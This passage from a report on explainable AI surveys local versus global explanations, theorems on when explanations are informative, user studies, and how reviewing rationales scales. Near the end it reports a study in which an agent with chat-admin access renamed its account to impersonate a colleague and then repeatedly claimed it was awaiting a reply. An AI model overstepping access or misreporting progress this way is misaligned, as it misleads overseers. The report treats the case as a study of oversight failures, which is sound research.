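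Yet participants showed no significant preference for the path-based explanations over those based on the sample. They also couldn't reliably identify false statements. In interviews, some said they had liked an explanation as much or more even though it didn't fit the robot's strategy, because it could have been true of a different robot. The strong preference for SySLLM's text is therefore weak evidence that its readers understood the agents better.

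The tree needs structured information, such as a list of rooms and whether the robot has explored each one, so it can't work directly from images. It may also choose the same action as the agent for different reasons, like the surrogate that predicted loan decisions from savings.

Two papers from 2026 change the training instead of adding a description afterwards. *Translate Policy to Language* (Yang et al., 2026) trains the language model that writes the explanations. People and language models predicted agents' decisions more accurately from these explanations than from those written by models trained with other methods.

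*Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (Srivastava et al., 2026) makes language part of how the agent learns. A language model helps to generate rules, the agent learns a new policy guided by them, and the cycle repeats. In three studies, the rules also helped people perform tasks better. A developer can read the rules to see part of what shaped the agent's behaviour, but they may not be a complete global explanation, because the method is designed to work even when no rule in ordinary language can fully describe the policy.

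## Can local explanations reveal how the whole system behaves?

The merged rules and agent summaries described so far rest on samples of decisions, and researchers evaluated them experimentally. Theorists have asked what an explanation of one decision can prove about the system's other decisions. In general it proves very little, but it proves more if the reader also knows the system is fairly simple or if the explanation comes with a guarantee about similar cases.

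### Local and global relevance

In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) measure how far a set of features determines a decision. Let f be the system, x a case, K a set of features, and z a random case that matches x on every feature in K.

local relevance of K at x = P(f(z) = f(x))

global relevance of K = average local relevance of K over all cases x

Suppose half of the lender's applicants earn at least £25,000, half have a debt ratio of at most 40%, and income and debt ratio are unrelated. The four possible kinds of applicant are then equally common. Davies, a new applicant, fails both tests. The last four columns give the relevance of each set of features.

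| Applicant | Income test | Ratio test | Decision | No features | Income | Ratio | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke | Pass | Pass | Approved | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Adams | Pass | Fail | Refused | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Brown | Fail | Pass | Refused | 3/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Davies | Fail | Fail | Refused | 3/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Global | – | – | – | 5/8 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 |

Income alone determines the outcome for Brown, because the program refuses everyone who fails the income test. Nobody could work out from Brown's explanation that income's global relevance is only 3/4, because that figure also reflects Clarke and Adams, whose outcomes depend on more than income.

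In the row for Adams, the chance that a random applicant gets the same decision as Adams is 3/4 when no features are known. Adding income lowers it to 1/2, because the program refuses only half of the people who pass the income test. Adding a feature can therefore lower local relevance, but Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) prove in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that it never lowers global relevance.

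Relevance also differs from fidelity. A surrogate that refused everyone would match the program 75% of the time, and no surrogate that used only income could do better. Yet learning people's incomes raises global relevance from 5/8 to 3/4, because income alone determines the decision in half of the cases.

### What does one explanation rule out?

Before seeing an explanation, a person may know only that the system belongs to some large set of functions, such as all decision trees. Seeing the system's decision in one case rules out functions that would have given a different output for that case. The explanation rules out functions that would have received a different explanation. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it leaves a set of functions that is less complex, not merely smaller.

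They measure this with Rademacher complexity. Pick n cases at random and toss a coin for each, so that σᵢ is +1 or −1. Then find the function g in the set that matches the tosses best:

Rademacher complexity = average of the largest possible (1/n) × Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ)

If, for every pattern of tosses, some function in the set matches it, the set places no limit on what the system does with those cases. Suppose there is one case and two candidate functions, which output 0.2 and 0.8 for it. Each function's match is the toss multiplied by its output. The best match is 0.8 for a toss of +1 and −0.2 for a toss of −1, so the average is 0.3. If an explanation rules out either function, the average drops to 0.

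Now suppose a lender scores applicants by income and approves scores above zero. Let u be the difference between an applicant's income and £30,000, in units of £10,000. Here are two possible scoring curves:

A = 0.2 + 0.1u

B = 0.2 + 0.1u − 0.1u²

| Income | Score on curve A | Score on curve B |
|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| £40,000 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| £60,000 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

A gradient explanation gives the slope of the score at one point. At £30,000 both curves have a score of 0.2 and a slope of 0.1, so an applicant with that income would get the same explanation from either. But curve B leads to a refusal at £60,000.

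Many other curves would fit too. For any finite list of other applicants, and any scores assigned to them, some smooth curve passes through all those scores and bends within a tiny interval around £30,000 to have the right score and slope there. Günther and colleagues use this kind of bending to prove that a gradient is uninformative if the system could be any differentiable function. The slope rules out some functions, but the rest can match the coin tosses just as well as before.

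They prove similar results for other explanations.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the system could be | Informative if the system must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, or any polynomial | A function with limited slope and curvature |
| SHAP values | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
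| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |

The result for SHAP is the most surprising, because SHAP uses cases far from the one it explains. But the SHAP values for one applicant depend only on the system's average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one exact feature value with that applicant. A deep enough tree can isolate each of the other applicants in a tiny region and give them any score without changing those SHAP values. SHAP recovers each feature's contribution when a model is a sum of functions of single features, but even for these models, SHAP values are uninformative if the functions can be trees of any depth.

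This argument depends on features such as exact income, where two people almost never have the same value. SHAP values are informative if the system gives the same output throughout each cell of a known grid. An application form with only yes-or-no questions is closer to this case, so the negative result matters less there.

### What would make an explanation informative?

One remedy is for the lender to guarantee that the slope of its scoring curve never changes by more than β per £10,000 of income. Then the score at a distance u from £30,000, measured in units of £10,000, must lie within βu²/2 of the straight line 0.2 + 0.1u. If β is 0.02, the score at £60,000 is between 0.41 and 0.59, which means approval. If β is 0.2, the score could be anywhere from −0.4 to 1.4, which allows curve B. Limiting only the size of the slope, rather than how fast it changes, is not enough, because the curve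 could still change direction immediately.

This example also shows a gap in the theory. Günther and colleagues count any reduction in complexity, however small, as informative, so a gradient counts as informative when β is 0.2, even though it doesn't settle the decision at £60,000. They say the next step is to measure how much information an explanation carries.

The other remedy is to make the explanation cover a region. A developer can certify that the explanation changes only slowly among nearby cases. An anchor with 100% precision is informative for trees of any depth, because everyone who meets its conditions gets the same decision. A counterfactual that is provably the nearest case with a different outcome is also informative for such trees, because every closer case must share the original outcome. But software usually searches for a nearby counterfactual without proving that it is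 the nearest.

For text, such guarantees may not exist. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) considers explanations that select part of an input and guarantee the same decision for every input containing that part. The word "great" can't guarantee a positive label, because the negative review "not great" also contains it. If a review consists only of the word "great", there is nothing more to select, so no explanation can give the guarantee. The paper proves that a method can give guaranteed explanations for all cases if and only if no case is contained in another with a different label. A complete loan application with a fixed list of features never contains another, so a guaranteed explanation is always possible, though it may have to list every feature.

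Nine of the ten datasets examined, which covered molecules, proteins, peptides and text sentiment, had at least one such conflict. No classifier that matched all the labels in those nine datasets could have guaranteed explanations for every case. In a dataset of enzymes, only 2.2% of cases were contained in a case with a different label, but removing the conflicts would have required changing 82% of the labels. The result depends on what an explanation may select. An explanation that could also mention what is absent, such as the lack of "not" before "great", would avoid this particular conflict.

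### Do many explanations add up?

Günther and colleagues argue that if each explanation is uninformative in their sense, so is any number of them together. Research on copying models from their explanations seems to contradict this. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018), researchers rebuilt a small image classifier to 95% accuracy with 10 gradient explanations, compared with 1,000 ordinary queries. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, describes an attack that used 1,000 queries for counterfactuals to build a surrogate with about 93% fidelity to a model trained on US census data. Another attack recovered the exact behaviour of decision trees and random forests from counterfactuals that were the best in their neighbourhood.

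The attackers had an easier task than the one in the theorem because their targets were not arbitrary functions. Assuming that the target is a neural network of moderate size, or a forest with a limited number of trees, excludes nearly all the functions that make explanations uninformative. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) makes such assumptions explicit. It relates the number of counterfactuals to the error in the copied model when, for example, the boundary between approval and refusal is convex or the model's output can't change too steeply. A large collection of local explanations can therefore reveal a great deal about a real system, provided the assumptions about that system are correct.

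### Does the theorem settle what the law requires?

Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local methods could satisfy Article 86 of the EU AI Act unless developers add information about the system's simplicity or the explanation's stability.

This does not follow from the theorem alone, because the theorem is about learning a function, and someone who wants the reason for one decision may not need to learn the function. For example, Adams's counterfactual is that a ratio of 40% would have got her the loan. If the program could be any decision tree, this explanation is uninformative in the technical sense, because knowing one more point does not constrain the rest of the tree. But it is true, it rules out every program that would have refused her at 40%, and it gives her something to aim for.

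Günther and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that local methods work by testing the system on other cases, so their explanations inevitably depend on how it behaves in those cases, and that nobody can judge a method from isolated explanations. This is a good reason to test a method on many cases before relying on it, but it doesn't show that each person who receives an explanation must be able to infer how the system treats everyone else.

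The theorem matters more when Adams acts on what she has learned. By the time she applies again, her ratio may be 39% and her income £40,500. A counterfactual about one exact combination of figures doesn't guarantee approval for her new figures, but an explanation covering the surrounding region could.

The lender may also be able to supply the missing information easily, for example by telling applicants or a regulator that its software limits trees to a depth of six. The explanations are then informative in the theorem's sense, although this doesn't establish that they are informative enough for any legal purpose.

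A different argument supports the legal conclusion more firmly. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) considered cases where the people giving and receiving an explanation have opposing interests. The explanation can depend on the method and its settings, as with American lenders' reasons for refusing credit, so a company could choose the explanation that suits it. This is a problem even for an applicant who wants to know only about her own case.

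### Is the whole system harder to explain than one decision?

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) prove in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that for some models, but not all, explaining every decision takes more computation than explaining one. They study sets of features that are sufficient for a decision. A set is sufficient for one applicant if the applicant's values for those features guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. It is globally sufficient if this holds for every possible applicant.

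| Model | Smallest set for one decision | Smallest set for all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves all NP-complete or coNP-complete problems, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still. Explaining the whole model is therefore harder than explaining a single decision for linear models and easier for the other two, though it remains hard for neural networks.

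Suppose a points system, which is a linear model, gives an applicant 5 points for a permanent job, 4 for owning a home, 3 for a long-held bank account and 1 for savings, and requires 7 to pass. For an applicant who has all four, a program can add the largest items first until the total reaches 7. The job and the home give 9, so those two features are sufficient, and no single feature would be.

To find the global set, the program must determine whether each feature can ever change a decision. Savings matter only if some combination of the other items gives exactly 6 points. Those items can total only 0, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 or 12, so savings never change a decision. If the pass mark were 6, savings would matter to someone whose only other item was a job. Checking a feature this way requires searching for a combination with a particular total, and the number of combinations doubles with every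 added feature. This is the subset-sum problem, and nobody knows a method that solves it quickly in every case.

For trees and neural networks, the main difficulty is that one decision can have many local explanations. The applicant with all four assets has three smallest explanations, since any two of the job, the home and the account are enough. If there were 20 features worth one point each and a pass mark of 10, an applicant with all 20 would have 184,756 equally small explanations. In more complicated models, a program may have to search through a similar number of candidates to find the smallest.

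Bassan, Amir and Katz prove that globally there is only one minimal set. It contains exactly the features that change the decision in at least one possible case. In the points system, these are the job, the home and the account. A program can find this set by testing features one at a time, in any order, and discarding those that never change the decision.

For a decision tree, each test is quick. The program looks for two end points that give different decisions but could be reached by applicants who differ only in the discarded features. A tree with 100 end points has 4,950 pairs to check. Each test is hard for a neural network, but one per feature is enough, so verification software can sometimes run these tests.

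This result also gives an exact link between local and global explanations. Listing the features in every counterfactual that changes a single feature, across all possible cases, would give the minimal global set. But 20 yes-or-no features produce more than a million possible cases, and a feature could matter only in cases nobody examined.

### Finding the best few features

A set that must cover every possible case may include nearly all the features, even those that matter in only one case in a million. Bassan, Huang and Katz therefore allow some exceptions and accept any set whose global relevance reaches a chosen threshold. The minimal set is then no longer unique. At a threshold of 0.7, for example, either income or the debt ratio would be enough on its own for the lender's program.

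They can still find a minimal set by starting with all the features and removing them one at a time until removing any other would take the relevance below the threshold. This works because global relevance never rises when features are removed. Local relevance can rise, as it did for Adams, so stopping there might miss a smaller set that meets the threshold. For any model that gives its outputs quickly, the global method runs in polynomial time if relevance is calculated over a fixed dataset. For neural networks and ensembles of decision trees, no polynomial-time method can always do the same for single decisions unless P = NP.

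Koriche and Bounia object that a dataset covers only a tiny fraction of the possible cases. They also show how adding features greedily, one at a time, can fail. Suppose a lender approves everyone who has a guarantor, and approves other applicants only if they live and bank in the same half of the country. If all the answers are independent and evenly split, the guarantor alone has a relevance of 3/4. A greedy program picks the guarantor and then stops, because adding either location alone leaves the relevance at 3/4, even though adding both would raise it to 1.

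Their own method, the spectral explainer, first breaks the system into simple patterns. For the original lending program, let approval be +1 and refusal −1, and let I and R be +1 for a pass and −1 for a fail on income and the ratio:

f = −1/2 + I/2 + R/2 + IR/2

The last term is an interaction between the two tests. The squares of the four weights are 1/4 each, so they add up to 1. Koriche and Bounia prove that the global relevance of a set K is (1 + W)/2, where W is the sum of the squared weights for the terms that use only features in K. For income, those terms are the constant and I/2, so W is 1/2 and the relevance is 3/4, as in the first table.

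The algorithm doesn't need to see inside the system, but it must be able to run it on invented cases. It then works as follows:

1. Estimate the combined squared weight of large groups of patterns, discard groups that contribute little, and divide the rest until the important patterns are separate.
2. Discard features that have little influence in those patterns.
3. Try every set of up to k of the remaining features and return the one with the highest estimated relevance.

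With probability at least 1 − δ, the relevance of the result is within ε of the highest relevance any k features could have. The running time is polynomial in the number of features, d, and in (ck/ε)ᵏ, where c is the largest number of values a feature can have. It therefore grows moderately with d but steeply with k, the size of the explanation.

In tests on artificial functions like the guarantor example, the spectral explainer found the complete set in all 40 runs. When there were three or more features to find, the greedy method stopped at the misleading feature in 28 of 30 runs. The difference was much smaller for neural networks trained on nine real datasets, with every feature reduced to yes or no. The spectral explainer found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and the greedy method in 211, but the greedy method's relevance was never more than 0.018 below the best possible. The greedy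 method finished in a fraction of a second, while the spectral explainer took 4 to 41 minutes to choose five features on the datasets for which the paper reports times.

On a German credit dataset, the best three features were whether applicants had no current account, whether the loan ran for more than 18 months, and whether savings were below 100 marks. Two applicants who matched on all three would get the same prediction about 75% of the time. That leaves a good deal unexplained, and the three features don't show which answers lead to approval.

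The experiments also set ε to 0.35, so the guarantee allowed a relevance up to 35 percentage points below the best, though the actual results were much closer to the best. With about 60 features, a run took several hours, and no single feature had enough influence to remain after the second step.

The guarantee also assumes that the features are independent, which is rarely true of people's finances. Suppose every applicant either passes both the lender's income test and its ratio test or fails both. Income alone then predicts every real decision, so its relevance is 1. An algorithm that treated the two features as independent would also count applicants who pass only one test, like Adams and Brown, even though this population has none, and would report a relevance of 3/4.

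## Which kind do people understand better?

Experiments with predictive models and recommenders don't show that people understand either local or global explanations better overall. The results depend on what the researchers measured, such as whether people could predict the system's decisions, spot its errors, or rely on it appropriately (follow it when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong), or whether they felt satisfied with the explanation. The experiments do suggest that people often read an explanation of one decision as if it applied to the system's other decisions, although it proves little about them.

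Researchers have studied some of these outcomes more than others. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 27 studies that measured how useful an explanation was and two that measured reliance. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, found that 60 measured trust with surveys and questionnaires and 30 with other methods, such as interviews and observation.

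### The illusion of understanding

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people think they understand everyday devices much better than they do, and rate their understanding lower once they have to explain how the devices work. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues tested whether people who see local explanations have the same illusion about a whole model.

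Participants played private lenders on a crowd-lending website. A random forest predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven features, including credit history and number of dependants. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with cells coloured red where a feature raised the predicted risk and blue where it lowered it, according to SHAP values. They could load another 16 requests, or invent an applicant and see the prediction, but none of them received a global explanation.

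Forty people took part with a moderator present and 107 took part online. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages. A 4 meant knowing which features mattered more, and a 7 meant also knowing the effects of particular values and how features interacted.

| Stage | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
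| After describing the model in writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test of their understanding | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. Six asked for the predicted risk of a new request, with a choice of five bands such as 0–20%, and two asked which of three requests had the highest or lowest risk. Random guessing would get about 1.9 right on average. People with a moderator averaged 2.85 correct answers and people online averaged 2.66, so they had learned something, but much less than they thought.

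People's ratings fell when they saw their test results, not when they took the test, and 67% of the online group lowered their rating at that point. Ratings in the moderated group had dropped earlier, when people had to describe the model in writing. The online group spent less time on every task (3.8 minutes exploring the SHAP values, compared with 9.8 in the moderated group) and mostly did not notice the gaps in their understanding until they saw their scores.

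Chromik and colleagues had expected two mistakes to cause the illusion. People generalize from a few cases and forget the exceptions. They also assume that because they know what each feature did in some cases, they know how the model combines features in every case. SHAP makes the second mistake easy because it gives each feature its own number, even when the feature's effect depends on other features.

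The lender's program can illustrate this. Suppose someone has seen the SHAP values for Adams and Brown and wants to predict the output for Clarke. In Adams's explanation, a sufficient income adds 1/6. In Brown's, an acceptable debt ratio adds 1/6. Clarke has both, so the natural estimate is the average output plus the two contributions:

1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 2/3

The real output is 1, because passing one test counts for more when the applicant also passes the other. Both explanations were correct, but the reader assumed that the value of a sufficient income for Adams, 1/6, was the same for every applicant. In a study that scored estimates in bands of 20 percentage points, an estimate of 67% instead of 100% would be wrong.

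Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, and they made similar mistakes. One decided that credit history affected the prediction independently of everything else, then loaded more requests and found an exception. Some remembered striking combinations, such as self-employed people in rural areas being high risk, but missed that another feature, such as gender, also affected the prediction.

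Local explanations can be responsible for only part of this illusion. The online group rated their understanding at 4.33 before seeing any explanation, and the SHAP values raised that rating by only 0.42. Everyone saw explanations before taking the test, so the study can't show whether the explanations improved people's predictions. It also can't show that a global explanation would have prevented the illusion.

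A small follow-up study suggests that adding a global explanation to local ones is not enough for people to understand a model. In *Making SHAP Rap*, Chromik gave 16 people local explanations, short written comments, orange warnings about unusual effects, and a global chart of how each feature value had affected predictions across the data. Eleven people thought they understood at least which features mattered most, but only six of them predicted the model's outputs better than chance, even though everyone could consult the global chart during the test. The study had no comparison group.

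### Predicting the system's decisions

Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) compared local and global explanations directly in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*. They used small decision trees that predicted whether a patient would develop coronary heart disease. Each of 49 people recruited online saw both kinds of explanation for several patients.

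The local explanation was the path through the tree for one patient. For example, Mr Bender was at high risk because his body mass index was unhealthy and he drank more than a certain amount, even though he was not a heavy smoker and did not have high cholesterol. The global explanation listed all the rules that led to a high-risk prediction and then stated which rule applied to him, so it contained the local explanation.

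Afterwards, participants selected the features they thought mattered to the model. The error is the share of features they wrongly selected or wrongly left out. They also rated their understanding of how the model would behave for another patient, and these ratings were rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Explanation | Error | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Local, smaller tree | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Local, larger tree | 0.13 | 0.67 |
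| Global, smaller tree | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| Global, larger tree | 0.30 | 0.74 |

People made more than twice as many errors with global explanations but felt they understood both kinds equally well. However, the error measure favours local explanations. Answers about a local explanation were scored against the features on the patient's path, while answers about a global one were scored against all the features in the tree. Someone who remembered only Mr Bender's BMI and drinking would miss two features by the local standard (smoking and cholesterol) and three by the global standard, which adds HDL cholesterol.

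The four explanations also came from four different trees, and nobody had to predict the result for a new patient. The experiment shows that people absorb less of a longer explanation, but not that someone who has read one path knows more about the model than someone who has read all the rules. Wording also mattered, since about half the participants or more left out features introduced by "even if" in the harder explanations.

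In *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, Radensky, Downey and colleagues included a real prediction task. Their system recommends computer-science papers on a chosen topic. Its local explanation lists the two to four terms that counted most for one paper, and its global explanation lists the 80 terms most closely related to the whole feed. In a controlled study of 30 computer-science researchers, half used the system once with each kind of explanation, and the other half had both at once.

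One feed of recommended papers was supposed to cover misinformation on social media, but the relevant papers in it were all about coronavirus. Participants ranked three relevant papers as they thought the system would. In the correct ranking, the paper on misinformation unrelated to coronavirus came last. There was no significant difference in prediction between local explanations, global explanations and both together. The study of GloVE's merged rules also found no significant difference in prediction, but it compared two global explanations with each other.

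### Spotting errors and unfairness

Radensky and colleagues also showed each participant six recommended papers, half of them irrelevant to the topic. Participants marked each paper as relevant or not and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The rating was added to their score if they were right and subtracted if they were wrong, so scores could range from −42 to 42. Again, the type of explanation made no significant difference.

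There may have been a difference in speed. On the misinformation feed, people with only the global explanation finished the ranking task faster than people with both explanations (p = 0.018). People with both were also slower when looking for irrelevant papers. But the researchers had not planned these comparisons or corrected for making several of them, and only 22 people used that feed in each comparison of the three conditions. In a follow-up with time limits, no condition had an evident advantage in accuracy. The participants were already used to judging papers by their titles, so explanations could add little.

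In an earlier exploratory study by the same team, also with 30 researchers, people who had both local and global explanations were more confident that they could explain how the system should improve than people who had only local ones (p = 0.030) or only global ones (p = 0.015). These differences were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the controlled study did not reproduce them. The comparisons also measured only people's confidence, not whether their suggestions would have worked.

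The scope of the explanation did matter when people judged fairness. Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 crowd workers to judge the fairness of a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Each worker saw one of four styles of explanation, two local and two global. The local styles were better at exposing unfairness in particular cases. The global styles made the model seem fairer to people who already trusted machine learning.

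The second result suggests that a global explanation published to reassure the public may mostly reassure people who needed no convincing. The first result does not mean that local explanations are enough for an audit, since only a comparison of many cases revealed the problem with the lender's 40 southern refusals.

### Relying on the system appropriately

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed two experiments in which 242 people decided on loan applications or job candidates. Everyone saw an AI prediction and its confidence level. Some also saw how much each feature contributed, and others saw a "model-centric" explanation.

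When the AI was right, local explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 46%. The paper's coefficients imply that the probability of a correct decision rose from about 49% to 59% when the AI had low confidence, and from 73% to 81% when it had high confidence. The AI's confidence therefore mattered more than the type of explanation.

This is weaker support for local explanations than it seems. When the AI is right and there are only two options, a correct decision means agreeing with the AI, so anything that makes the AI more persuasive will improve the score. The loan experiment, which supplied 146 of the 242 participants, also compared two kinds of local explanation, because its model-centric explanations were anchors, which are local.

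The harder test is whether people reject bad advice. Cau and Spano had only 133 decisions on cases where the AI was wrong and unsure. In these cases, local explanations made people who dislike effortful thinking less likely to copy the AI's mistake, and people who enjoy it more likely to. The difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.041). The reported rates are also hard to reconcile with the regression. In the text, copying among people who dislike effortful thinking falls from 28% to 11%, but the coefficients for hiring decisions imply a fall from about 81% to 62%. This is too little evidence to justify Cau and Spano's suggestion to tailor explanations to people's thinking styles.

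The original loan experiment, in Cau and Spano's *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), had 288 participants and more conditions. Feature contributions did not improve accuracy compared with the other conditions. Counterfactuals did, although people found them harder to understand. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) similarly found that people who felt they understood the system, and trusted it, tended to follow it too often, while people who could correctly identify how its features worked made better decisions with it.

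People can also rely too little on a system, especially after it has made a visible mistake. Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021), in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, studied this with 449 people who ran a virtual lemonade stand for real money. Each day they decided how many cups to make, and from the third day they could use an adviser's number instead of their own. The advice was perfect until the seventh day, when the adviser recommended ten cups and nobody bought any.

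The algorithm's advice came with one of four labels. One gave no explanation. A "global" label mentioned data from lemonade stands over several years. The other two kept this information, but a "feature-based" label added the player's previous sales and market demand, and a "performance-based" label added that the algorithm was 90% certain. A fifth group was told that the advice came from a human expert.

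After the failure, the share of people taking the advice fell by 41% when it came with no explanation, 21% with the performance-based label and 16% with the feature-based label. The global label did not differ significantly from the others. The adviser soon became accurate again, so the people who kept using it chose well. But they could not have known it would, and the same labels might have kept them using a bad adviser.

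Ben David and colleagues treat the feature-based label as similar to a local explanation. Only the recommended number in the label changed from day to day, and the label never showed how sales or demand had led to that number. By this report's definitions, it is a global statement about the adviser's inputs, so the experiment mainly compares a shorter description with longer ones.

### Feeling satisfied

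Most people in the heart-disease study leaned towards global explanations. When Sivaprasad and colleagues grouped participants by their ratings and scores, 11 strongly preferred local explanations and 16 strongly preferred global ones. The other 22 rated global explanations slightly higher. Participants liked global explanations even though they rated them about twice as wordy as local ones and made more errors with them.

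By contrast, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a study of 100 people in which longer explanations slowed them down and left them less satisfied. The two results may be compatible. A global explanation of a tree with six end points is short enough to read in full, and many readers may accept extra length if they learn something new from it.

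In the lemonade game, people who had received an explanation from the algorithm offered an average of 1.8 coins (worth two US cents each) to keep the advice, compared with 1.0 for those who had received none. The type of explanation made no significant difference, even though one type was only a vague sentence about past data.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) helps explain why people are so easily satisfied. It compared charts explaining an AI's decisions with the same charts plus text from a language model. The text raised people's trust by 0.255 points, and a greater sense of understanding accounted for 0.239 points of that increase. If this sense of understanding is as unreliable as Chromik and colleagues found, the trust that comes from it will be unreliable too.

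Some recent studies can't separate the effects of local and global explanations. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) gave one group accuracy figures and another group the same figures with a picture. The picture combined a global map of where a model was uncertain with individual examples, so either part could account for any difference between the groups.

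### Where do the studies agree?

The most consistent finding is that people judge their own understanding badly. It appears with local explanations in Chromik's experiments, with global ones in the heart-disease study, and with both in the follow-up. A team that chooses between explanations by asking users which they understand better could easily choose the worse one.

The studies disagree about whether global explanations are worth adding. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that global explanations improved understanding and prevented excessive trust in some studies, but only increased people's workload in others. It suggests that the task explains the difference. Global explanations helped with tasks such as predicting reoffending from a table of data, where the data alone do not show why a feature should matter. They did not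 help when people could read a text and check the answer for themselves. The results for paper recommendations fit this pattern, though the survey's explanation rests on only a few studies. In experiments with game-playing agents, too, which part of an explanation was more useful depended on the question people had to answer.

### Do the results apply to developers and managers?

Most of these participants were crowd workers who spent less than an hour with a small model. The random forest used seven features, and the largest tree in the heart-disease comparison had ten end points. A developer may spend days on a system with thousands of features and can rerun it to test an idea.

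Expertise also seems to change which explanations people want and can use. Radensky and colleagues cite a study of data scientists in which novices preferred local explanations and experts preferred global ones. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes a 36-person test of software that builds models automatically. The participants had varied backgrounds, and only the machine-learning experts came to understand the learning process better. A format that confuses crowd workers may therefore still suit developers.

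False confidence probably carries over. Chromik and colleagues cite research in which data scientists and engineers trusted the charts from explanation tools without question and missed problems in the data and the model. The developers who compared four rankings of features in Okeson and colleagues' study also became less sure of what they knew, like the lenders who saw their test results.

The evidence on managers is limited by the tasks studied as well as by who took part. Participants judged single loans, patients, papers or defendants, or decided whether to take one day's advice. None had to choose a debt limit for 1,000 applicants or a cost setting for a whole workflow, the kinds of decisions where a global explanation should matter most.

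## What happens to review as workflows grow?

A reviewer has to come across a fault before recognising it. If a fault affects a share p of decisions, and the reviewer reads n rationales picked at random, then:

chance of reading at least one affected case = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of decisions affected | Rationales needed for a 95% chance | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1 hour |
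| 5% | 59 | 2 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 hours |

The number of rationales a reviewer needs depends more on the share of decisions that are faulty than on the total number of decisions. If ten of 1,000 decisions are faulty, the reviewer needs 258 rationales, and if 1,000 of 100,000 are faulty, about 299. If the system grows to 100,000 decisions and the fault still affects only ten, the reviewer needs about 26,000.

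These figures are also based on the optimistic assumption that the reviewer will recognise the fault on reading the rationale. A rationale may omit the factor that decided the case, and people overlook visible errors.

### Faults that lie between steps

Some faults don't appear in any single rationale. Suppose one step of a lender's workflow reads a payslip and correctly records an income of £3,000 a month. A later step treats the figure as yearly income and refuses the loan because £3,000 is below the £25,000 floor. Each rationale is reasonable on its own. The reviewer can find the fault only by reading them together, and a random sample of 299 rationales out of 1,000 has a 9% chance of including both.

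Such a fault could go unnoticed in any pair of steps, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of steps. A workflow with six steps has 15 pairs, and one with 100 steps has 4,950.

Reviewers can sample whole runs instead of single rationales, but this takes much longer. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of runs, a reviewer needs to read 299 runs, however many steps each one has. At two minutes a step, that takes about 60 hours for a six-step workflow and about 1,000 hours for a 100-step one.

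Dependence between steps also makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. If one misread payslip affects all ten steps of a run, reading ten rationales from that run is little better than reading one. A reviewer who reads 300 rationales from 30 such runs has a 26% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of runs, compared with 95% if each rationale came from a separate run.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a real run of this kind. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for Alex's reply. The run had 98 agent actions, so a rationale picked at random would most likely be one of these reports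 and would look reasonable.

The same paper examines 95 failed runs, which a language model annotated. Faults typically entered 18% of the way through a run and typically stayed hidden for another 67% of it. In 72% of the runs, something in the trace contradicted the mistaken belief before the failure. A reviewer could in principle have noticed the contradiction, but only by comparing steps that might be far apart.

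### What do people miss in a full list of steps?

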